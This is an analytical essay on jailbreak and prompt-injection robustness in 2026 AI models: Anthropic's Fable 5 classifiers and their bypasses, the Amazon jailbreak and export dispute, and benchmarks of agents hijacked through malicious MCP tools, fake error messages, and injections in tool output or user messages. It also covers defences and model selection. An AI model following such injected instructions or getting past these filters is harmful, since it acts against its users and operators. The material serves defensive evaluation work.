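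The training can be worthwhile even if it makes the model somewhat less capable. With 10 attacks per 1,000 tasks, the retrained model could complete five percentage points fewer tasks and still be as good as the untrained candidate, before counting the cost of training. With one attack per 1,000 tasks, it could lose only half a point. OpenAI's claim that the training didn't affect capabilities therefore matters most for products that attackers rarely target.

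The amount of computing power needed is harder to generalise about. For image classifiers in 2019, Zhang, Xing and colleagues wrote that adversarial training was typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, though newer algorithms were already removing most of the difference. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues don't express this in hours or dollars, but for comparison, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A large developer can spread the cost of an attacker like GPT-Red over many models, since it can also help train GPT-5.6's successors. A small company with only one product may do better to buy a more robust model or limit what its agent is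 allowed to do.

More training is also the wrong fix when the model lacks the information it needs. If a homework tutor can't tell teachers from pupils, training it to resist pupils who pose as teachers will make it less helpful to real teachers. Giving teachers separate accounts would solve the problem without changing the model.

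## Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 preview: dangerous capabilities released behind filters

A candidate model can resist attack as well as the production model and still be more dangerous to release, because someone who jailbreaks a model can use its capabilities. A model that is better at breaking into computers is therefore more useful to a successful attacker.

Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it wanted to sell the public a model that could write working attacks on a web browser. OpenAI faced it later that month with GPT-5.6. Both companies added filters to their models and accepted that the filters would also block some legitimate work.

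### Why matching the old attack success rate may not be enough

In the worked example, the expected loss from attacks was the number of attacks × the attack success rate × the loss from each success. For misuse, it helps to split that loss in two. Let w be the chance that a jailbroken model manages the harmful task, and H the harm if it does. With a attackers and an attack success rate of s,

expected harm = a × s × w × H

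Anthropic's system card for the new model gives values of w for several tasks. In one, each model received crashes found in Firefox 147 and had to turn one into a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take control. Claude Opus 4.8, the production model, succeeded in 8.8% of trials. The new model, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4%. (The test left out some of the browser's own defences, so real attacks would be harder.)

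Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse each model and 5% get past its protections. The 50 who succeed would get about 4 working exploits from Opus 4.8 and about 44 from the new model. The attack success rate is the same, but the expected harm is ten times as large. To keep it level, the new model's rate would have to fall to

s₁ = s₀ × w₀ ÷ w₁ = 5% × 8.8 ÷ 88.4 ≈ 0.5%

How far the attack success rate must fall depends heavily on the task. On CyberGym, where the model reproduces a known flaw from a description, the model's success rate rose only from 78.1% to 83.8%, so cutting the attack success rate from 5% to 4.7% would be enough to offset the gain. The model's success rate rose most on the harder task, where misuse probably also does more damage. A more capable model may also attract more attackers, in which case the attack success rate would have to be lower still.

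This calculation counts all the harm done with the new model, including harm that the same people could have done with the old one. For each person who could already get past Opus 4.8's protections, the release adds only w₁ − w₀, which is about 40 extra exploits in the Firefox example and about 3 extra successes on CyberGym. Whether to count total harm or only added harm became important within days of the release.

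### One model with two sets of protections

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it announced two versions of the same underlying model in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went on general sale. Fable 5 adds classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A further classifier covers work on building frontier AI models.

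The cybersecurity filter works in stages:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activity and screens all traffic.
2. If something looks suspicious, the probe passes the conversation to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it.
3. As described earlier, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps, with a notice to the user, and fails through the programming interface unless the developer has arranged a fallback.

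When a classifier wrongly flags a legitimate request, users lose much less if a weaker model answers it than if it is refused. Suppose Fable 5 completes 88% of legitimate tasks, Opus 4.8 completes 80%, and the classifiers wrongly stop 5%. With refusals, users would get 0.95 × 88% = 83.6% of their tasks done. With Opus 4.8 as a fallback, they would get 0.95 × 88% + 0.05 × 80% = 87.6% done, only 0.4 points less than with no filter.

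An attacker whose request is blocked gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given anyway. In effect, Anthropic decided request by request whether to replace the production model, and kept it for anything that looked dangerous. But this doesn't protect anyone if attackers can get their requests past the classifiers.

### How well the filters held

Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get each target model to complete a short offensive task, and it could rewind whenever the target blocked it. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

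Multiplying these rates by the Firefox results gives 57% × 8.8% = 5.0% for Opus 4.8 and 5% × 88.4% = 4.4% for Fable 5. By this crude measure, a roughly elevenfold gain in resistance only just offsets a tenfold gain in ability. The measure is probably unfair to Fable 5, because the attacker's tasks were mostly simple and Fable 5's filters may well stop a larger share of serious attempts. Still, the fall from 57% to 5% might be roughly what was needed to keep the overall risk from rising.

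In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours to get past safeguards on Opus 4.8 similar to those on Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task, but no universal jailbreak. However, they couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind after a block. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier method and got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite Fable-style safeguards.

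The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably a whole one. The institute warned that its timings don't measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

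Anthropic expected the filters to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable, and it planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. The speed of the response can matter more than the average attack success rate. If 1,000 people attack each day and one in 1,000 succeeds, there are 365 successes a year. A published jailbreak that works for all of them for a single day adds about 1,000 more. No attack success rate measured before release captures this risk, which depends on how soon the company notices the jailbreak and how long the repair takes.

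### Where the new model did worse

The table compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the extra classifiers. The injection results are for single attempts with thinking on.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 95.24% | 90.25% |
| Permitted security requests completed | 94.84% | 99.64% |
| Coding injections that succeeded, no safeguards | 7.03% | 0.45% |
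| Computer-use injections that succeeded, no safeguards | 7.14% | 0.82% |
| Browser injections that succeeded, no safeguards | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| Browser injections that succeeded, existing safeguards | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Browser injections that succeeded, updated safeguards | 0.08% | 0% |

The model recovered most of the resistance to prompt injection that Opus 4.8 had lost in coding and computer use. But it complied with malicious coding requests about twice as often as Opus 4.8 did, whereas under the argument from capability it should have complied less often. Fable 5's classifiers cover much of this gap for the public, while Anthropic relies on vetting for the Glasswing partners.

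The browser results show that a safeguard built for one model may not suit the next. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were about equally easy to attack. The existing safeguards stopped 98% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 but only 78% of those on Mythos 5, so a company that kept its old filter without re-testing would have let through 13 times as many attacks as before. Anthropic re-tested and built a better filter, but its system card describes the rollout as still planned, so early users of Fable 5 in a browser may for a time have been less protected than they were with Opus 4.8.

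Performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm also fell. Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of them, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 70% for Mythos Preview, though the margins of error were 10 to 14 points. Anthropic's standing instructions for its own app raised Fable 5's rate to 96%, but developers who build on the model need to write similar instructions themselves to get this benefit.

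### How often the filters got in the way

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but outside evaluators saw very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs.

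These figures are compatible because they describe different work. If 3% of sessions concern biology or security and 90% of those fall back, along with 1% of all other sessions, the overall rate is

0.03 × 90% + 0.97 × 1% ≈ 3.7%

The filter leaves more than 96% of sessions uninterrupted, but it interrupts a biologist nine times out of ten. A benchmark made up of a biologist's tasks would show that higher interruption rate.

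How often the filters appear to intervene also depends on whether you count runs or turns. On ExploitBench they flagged 99% of runs but took an average of 27 turns to do so, which means they intervened on only about 4% of turns up to that point. A long coding job gives a sensitive filter many more chances to fire than a short chat does, and most sessions may be short chats. People who keep hitting the filter may also take their work elsewhere, which would lower the average intervention rate without helping them.

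The 95% figure also doesn't show how many of the interruptions were mistakes. If the filters interrupt 40 sessions in 1,000, and one session in 1,000 is malicious, at least 39 of the 40 are false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the cyber and biology filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was being consistent.

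The safeguards also reduced independent testing. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days to help it spot new attacks, and some evaluators withheld their private test questions as a result.

The broad filters seem defensible given the alternatives. Anthropic later wrote that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A biologist whose question goes to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before Fable 5 existed, and everyone else gets a better model sooner. The argument is weaker for developers whose requests simply fail, and it assumes that the filters work against the people they are meant to stop.

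### The June dispute

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, while Opus 4.8 stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

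The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so most of what outsiders know about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

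Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, w₁ − w₀ was about zero for these tasks, so the jailbreak added almost no harm however often it worked.

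That is a good answer to the claim that this jailbreak was dangerous, but a less complete one to the worry that the filter had failed at all. The filter was the only thing keeping the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too risky to release without it, and an official who sees it fail on an easy task can't be sure that it will work on a hard one. However, Anthropic had said from the start that some jailbreaks would succeed, and the UK institute had found one before the launch. The company argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. That is probably true if the standard is no successful jailbreaks at all.

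Most outside reactions to the order were hostile. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. The question was fair because the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it.

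The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports a small test by the benchmark project BridgeMind in which 9 of 12 debugging tasks were rerouted to Opus 4.8 and counted as zero. Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, about what a perfect result on the other three tasks would earn. The drop overstates the damage, since a real user would have received Opus 4.8's answers. But by Anthropic's own account, the behaviour the classifier blocks was never dangerous, so programmers put up with these interruptions for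 very little extra security. The classifier did fix the bypass that had set off the order.

### Measuring a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others then began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. In the version Anthropic published, the rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other three factors.

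One of the examples concerns Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have been dangerous, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it. By the same reasoning, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would score at or near zero.

Counting only added harm makes sense for judging one jailbreak, but it works less well as a standard for releases, because each new model raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If five developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds little, even though attackers end up with far more capability than they started with. As with small losses of robustness, the remedy is to compare each release with a fixed reference point as well as with the latest rival.

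### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that, at the US government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first, and that OpenAI had told the government who they were. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* suggested that OpenAI emphasized jailbreaks because of what had just happened to Anthropic.

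On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had thought too risky for general release in April. Sol found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI judged that it did not reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI's filters check an answer while the model is writing it. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold it if the review finds a violation. Repeated warnings can lead to a review of the whole account, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional who asks similar questions.

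OpenAI's system card for the preview argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that safeguards along the chain can interrupt it. If an attack needs five steps, each with a safeguard that independently lets through 30% of attempts, about 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵) succeed. But if the same 30% get past every safeguard because one technique defeats them all, 30% succeed. This is a good reason to search for universal jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with the 700,000 GPU hours mentioned earlier. That figure measures the effort put into the search and doesn't show how much more resistant the model became as a result.

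A preview like this is useful for measuring false alarms because nearly all the users are legitimate, so nearly every block is a mistake. OpenAI said one aim was to learn whether users could still do their normal work. But the preview shuts out the people most likely to attack, so OpenAI had to rely on hired testers and automated attacks to measure resistance. Anthropic's general release, by contrast, exposed its filters to everyone at once.

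Restricted access also keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems, which is why OpenAI objected to making it the normal practice. In this case the wait was short. GPT-5.6 Sol reached ChatGPT's paying users six weeks later, on 6 August.

### Narrower filters and verified users

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it published no figures for how many each version misses, so readers can't tell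 whether the change weakened protection.

By then the fallback model was Claude Opus 5, which makes each remaining false alarm less disruptive. A blocked attacker also gets answers from a better model than in June. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's ability in biology, and the company will have to recheck this each time it upgrades the fallback.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, each with a less restricted Mythos counterpart. The outside red-team study described earlier found that two kinds of attack succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, although a more capable model should have a lower rate. Two kinds of attack are too few to show that the cyber or biology filters had weakened, but the result is a reason to re-test them with every update.

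For specialists, the larger change may be in who can avoid the filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cyber defence or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verification programmes. Verifying users can sometimes help distinguish a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner who sends the same request. Students and small laboratories that can't get verified still have to use the filtered model.

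## Companies choosing among suppliers' models

Most companies that use AI can't retrain a model that is too easy to attack, but they can choose among suppliers' models, limit what a model may do and add their own protections. When a supplier releases a new version or a cheaper rival appears, they face the same kind of choice as Anthropic or OpenAI, but they usually have to rely only on published scores. Those scores may include safeguards that the customer won't have. Developers who called Opus 4.8 directly had reason to suspect this.

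A benchmark published in October 2025 suggested that the most capable models on sale were also the easiest to attack. If so, every purchase would involve a tradeoff between capability and attack resistance.

### Ten models and 2,000 attacks

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs, and it returns a response. All of this reaches the model as text written by whoever runs the tool.

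Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, collected 304 working tools and wrote 65 user tasks for them, such as finding national parks in California with hiking trails. They altered working tools to make 405 malicious ones, then combined these with the tasks to produce 2,000 attacks of 12 types. One malicious tool is advertised as the best in the world. Another returns a fake error message telling the agent to run a command before it can get its result, and another returns text made to look like a new message from the user. A successful attack might make the agent change a phone number in a file or give the attacker a way to log in. The tools actually ran, so the researchers could check whether the file had changed.

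The table shows results for six of the ten models, averaged over the attack types, with one attempt per attack. The last column is a combined score.

| Model | Tasks completed under attack | ASR | Net Resilient Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.9% | 52.5% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 60.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.0% | 58.6% | 29.8% |
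| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.5% | 23.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 19.7% | 27.4% |

Models that completed more tasks also tended to fall for more attacks. Across all ten models, the correlation between task completion and attack success was about 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two rise exactly in step. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that attackers also need the agent to use tools and follow instructions, so a model that is better at both is more useful to attackers too. A comparison of Qwen3 8B with and without reasoning before acting supports this explanation. With reasoning, it completed 65% of tasks instead of 51%, and its attack success rate rose from 47% to 57%.

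However, part of the correlation comes from how the benchmark scores attacks. In three of the 12 attack types, the tool has an extra input asking for the name of the AI model. An agent that fills it in completes the user's task and the attacker's in the same step. On the basic version of this attack, Llama 3.1 8B completed both tasks at the same rate, 46.25%. Leaving out these three types lowers the correlation to about 0.56, and with only ten models, chance alone would produce one that strong about one time in ten. Leaving them out also lowers GPT-5's ASR from 37% to 21%, not far above Llama 3.1 8B's 17%, although GPT-5 completed far more tasks. Most companies would also be much less concerned about an agent revealing which model it runs on than about an agent giving a stranger a login.

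### What the combined score hides

Net Resilient Performance (NRP) multiplies the share of tasks completed under attack, PUA, by the share of attacks that fail:

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

This is the combined score from the worked example, except that utility is measured during attacks. For two of the models,

DeepSeek-V3.1: 0.8637 × (1 − 0.6094) = 0.337

Llama 3.1 8B: 0.3410 × (1 − 0.1974) = 0.274

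A company that ranked the models by NRP would choose DeepSeek-V3.1, although attacks succeeded against it three times as often as against Llama 3.1 8B. That might be the right choice for an agent that summarises public research papers, since Llama 3.1 8B finished only a third of its tasks. For an agent that can spend money, neither model is acceptable without further protection, and the buyer could not tell this from the two scores.

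Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend net resilient performance (NRP) for choosing between models. They use it to prefer Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-4o mini, although 47% of attacks succeeded against Llama. NRP combines performance under attack (PUA) with attack success rate (ASR), but the two cover different sets of attacks. ASR includes four attack types that PUA leaves out because their tools do nothing useful, so no agent could complete the user's task with them. A buyer would do better to set a maximum ASR for each serious kind of harm, then compare utility among the models that stay within those limits.

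### Capable models that resist attack

Those ten models are now old. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly newer models on 728 combinations of task and attack, built from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents doing office, messaging, travel and banking work.

The researchers varied where the attacker's instruction appeared. In the standard test, the agent received a complete request, and the injection was in text that a tool returned. In another test, they left a necessary detail out of the request, such as the destination city, so the agent had to ask for it, and the injection came with the answer. This could happen if an agent asked its question in a shared Slack channel, or if the user copied the answer from a document that an attacker had altered. They also tried adding the instruction to the user's own message.

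The table shows seven of the ten models. The ASRs are for single attempts, and the ASRs for injections in an answer count only cases where the agent asked a question.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | ASR, tool output | ASR, answer to a question | ASR, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.4% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 54.0% |
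| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.1% | 65.4% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | 11.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.6% | 18.7% | 42.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 44.0% | 1.8% | 34.0% | 33.5% |

The number of tasks a model completes is only weakly related to how easy it is to attack through injections in tool output, with a correlation of about −0.2 across the ten models. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did well on both measures, while DeepSeek V3.2 completed most tasks but was vulnerable to most attacks. A company buying in 2026 could therefore have chosen a model that was both highly capable and highly resistant to these attacks.

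### Why the two studies disagree

No model appears in both studies, so we can't completely separate the possible causes, but the choice of models clearly matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have trained their recent models to resist injections, and attacks through tool output succeeded less than 3% of the time against every model from those companies in the newer study. Release date matters less than this training, since DeepSeek V3.2 is newer than o3 but was far easier to hijack.

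The kind of attack seems to matter even more. Moving the attacker's instruction into the user's own message changed the correlation between utility and ASR for the same ten models from weakly negative to strongly positive (about 0.9). This makes sense because a capable model follows instructions in its user's message, and nothing marked this one as someone else's.

This may also explain some of the results in MCP Security Bench. GPT-5 fell for 0.3% of the attacks in which a tool's response was disguised as a message from the user, but for 49% of those in which the attacker's instruction was in a tool's description. Agents using MCP receive tool descriptions in the system prompt, where developers put their own instructions. GPT-5 may have learned to treat tool responses as untrusted, but not text in the system prompt.

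The software around a model can also change which model resists attacks better. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) attacked four models in two kinds of agent. When the agent decided one step at a time, 90.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 85.8% against DeepSeek-v3. When it wrote a complete plan before starting, 71.2% succeeded against GPT-5 and 87.8% against DeepSeek-v3. A company that chose DeepSeek-v3 over GPT-5 based on the step-by-step results and then built a planning agent would have chosen the model that was easier to hijack.

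A more capable model is not necessarily easier to attack, but extra capability seems to help the attacker when the model can't tell, or hasn't learned to tell, whose instruction it is reading. Before choosing, a company should test each model in its own agent against the attacks it is worried about.

### Low ASR in a model that finishes little

In the newer study, injections in tool output succeeded against o3 only 1.8% of the time, but those in the answer to a question succeeded 34% of the time. The model also completed only 44% of tasks even without an attack. Sehwag and colleagues caution that a low attack success rate is less informative for such models, because an attack can fail when the agent is unable to carry it out.

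MCP Security Bench has a clearer example, an attack type in which the injection was in a file that the agent had to read, such as a page of museum opening hours. Five of the ten models had an attack success rate of zero, but they completed only 0%, 0%, 0%, 5% and 10% of these tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed all of them and followed the injection 75% of the time. An agent that never opens the file can't follow the instructions in it, so the five zeros are hardly evidence of resistance.

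A company that replaces such a model may therefore see its overall ASR rise even if the candidate is better at resisting the injections it reads, as with the two web-browsing agents in the first section. Going back to the old model would undo the rise, but the company would have to accept an agent that skips much of the work.

### Filters that make every model look safe

If protection outside the model stopped nearly all attacks, a buyer could ignore the model's own robustness. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, come close to recommending this. CAITLYN is software that inspects text before an agent reads it. It first checks for known attacks using quick rules, then uses a language model to examine whatever the rules let through. A slower component writes new rules when the software misses an attack.

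The researchers tested nine models in the same protected agent, running 240 attacks on each. At most 3.3% of attacks succeeded against any model, and none succeeded against five of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $0.0002 per case, compared with $0.053 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.084 for Claude Fable 5. The researchers concluded that companies should choose by utility and cost, because the protection was comparable for every model.

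The results support that advice only in part. The researchers give no ASRs for the nine models without CAITLYN, so we can't tell how much of the resistance came from the models themselves. Each model also did the inspecting for its own agent, so changing the model also changed the filter. The 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 8 attacks out of 240, against none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The benchmark contains no ordinary tasks. Its "utility" is the share of attack cases that the agent completed safely, which may be a poor guide to how well a model does a company's normal work. On a separate benchmark with harmless requests, CAITLYN wrongly blocked between 13% and 19% of them.

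New attacks are a more serious problem. The researchers wrote 200 that CAITLYN's rules didn't cover, such as a supplier's contact record with a false address in it. With CAITLYN in its original form, these succeeded 77% to 80% of the time in three agents, about as often as with no protection. After CAITLYN wrote four new rules based on its failures, the rate fell to about 39%, but those failures came from the same collection of attacks. In a separate test on attacks the researchers had held back, new rules raised the share detected from 16% to only 30%.

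An adaptive, automated attacker also got 38 of 113 previously blocked attacks past the four rules when it had their text and five tries per attack. CAITLYN then wrote another update that caught all 38 but raised the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. The recovery was quick, but a company may not learn that it needs such an update until an attack has succeeded.

When a filter misses an attack, the model's own resistance matters again. Take the ASRs of 2.1% for Opus 4.7 and 65.4% for DeepSeek V3.2, and suppose that a filter stops the same share of the successful attacks on each:

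| Successful attacks the filter stops | ASR with Opus 4.7 | ASR with DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 49% |

With the good filter, both models look fairly safe, and a buyer might reasonably take the cheaper one. With the poor filter, one of them is unusable for anything sensitive. The poor filter is plausible. A filter that Sehwag and colleagues tested only reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0% when the injection came in the answer to a question.

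### A zero that the system enforces

A company can restrict what the agent is able to do instead of trying to recognise hostile text. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared these approaches using 12 attack variants in 30 malicious scenarios, plus 20 harmless scenarios. Yin first put a gate around the model that refused any high-risk action unless the platform itself had a record of the user confirming it, and added a check that allowed only approved recipients and other permitted details. Yin then replaced the gate and the check with a simple keyword filter and a prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions.

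No attack succeeded against either the gate or the combination of prompt and keyword filter. With the gate, the model proposed the attacker's action in about half the cases, and the system blocked it. With the prompt and filter, the model proposed the action in 23% of cases but usually left out details needed to carry it out. That result depends on this model's behavior, and a different model might include the details. The prompt and filter also stopped all 20 harmless tasks, while the gate allowed all 20.

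The gate and the prompt have the same attack success rate, but the difference between them matters a great deal to a company that plans to change models. A new model can't forge the platform's record, so the gate should protect it equally well, but the prompt needs to be tested again with every model.

The argument is stronger than its evidence. Both results stayed at zero when Yin switched to a second model. On 576 banking attacks from AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 4.3% without protection, 1.9% with the prompt-based protection and 0.5% with the gate, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. In AgentDojo's travel, office and messaging tasks, the gate was not significantly better than no protection.

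The gate's failures also show what a company has to get right. All three successful banking attacks changed the user's password, an action whose details the gate didn't check. The gate also blocked some legitimate payments, including one to a new landlord who wasn't on the approved list, and the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. The gate had no control over what the agent wrote, so in the travel tests, about 20 attacks that changed only the agent's answer to the user succeeded with every version of the gate.

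*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a more flexible gate that checks where the important details of an action came from. For example, the gate allows a payment if the user's request names the recipient, but blocks it if the name appears only in an email that the agent has read. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either of two benchmarks, and agents completed nearly as many tasks under attack as they did without the gate.

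But users often don't name the recipient. In Yin's travel tests, the user's request included the legitimate target in only 3 of 20 tasks. A practical gate therefore has to rely on other sources, such as an address book, and the company has to decide which ones to trust. If an attacker can edit the address book, the gate will let the attack through.

A model's own robustness stops mattering only for actions that a gate fully controls. If a company's agent can do harm only by making payments, the company could build a good gate and then follow the advice to choose a model by utility and cost. But the company still needs a model that is hard to mislead if people act on what the agent tells them.

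### Cheap open-weight models

Companies now face this choice with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models appeal because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap.

The adopters have good reasons. In the CAITLYN test, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than 200 times as much per case as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can also decide when to upgrade. If it has the skill, it can train the model further to resist attacks, which customers of closed models usually can't do.

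A low price per request doesn't always mean a low price per finished task. In a 2025 comparison by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI (2026) later judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models, but Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that it was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the agency's benchmarks.

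The expected-cost rule shows when a cheaper model is worth some extra risk. Suppose the CAITLYN figures held for ordinary work, so that GPT-5.6 Sol cost 5.3 cents more per task than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but had a completion rate 11 percentage points higher and an ASR 3.3 points lower. If a completed task is worth $2, GPT-5.6 Sol's higher completion rate is worth 22 cents per task, which exceeds its extra cost even if there are no attacks. If a completed task is worth only 10 cents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about 4 cents better per task before counting attacks. If each successful attack costs $500, it remains better as long as fewer than about 1 in 400 tasks are attacked.

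The evidence on hijacking is less favourable to the Chinese models, but it varies by model. In 2025, CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. It later described GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

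PromptArmor's more recent *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models on long business tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and counts an attack as successful if it works within five attempts. The ASRs of the eight Chinese models ranged from 30.5% to 51.4%, and those of the 14 American models from 2.4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) to 91.4% (Grok 4.5). The six most resistant models and the two least resistant were all American. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red, had an ASR of 33.3%, slightly higher than two of the Chinese models. PromptArmor, a security company that advises on the risks of AI suppliers, uses its high success rates against leading models as a selling point, so the figures probably overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve, though they are still useful for comparing models.

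### Hijacking and country of origin

Public discussion often combines these results with other worries about China. For example, Axios quotes a reaction to the 2025 evaluation that cites in one sentence both how easily the models are subverted and how often they repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI found both problems, but they call for different responses.

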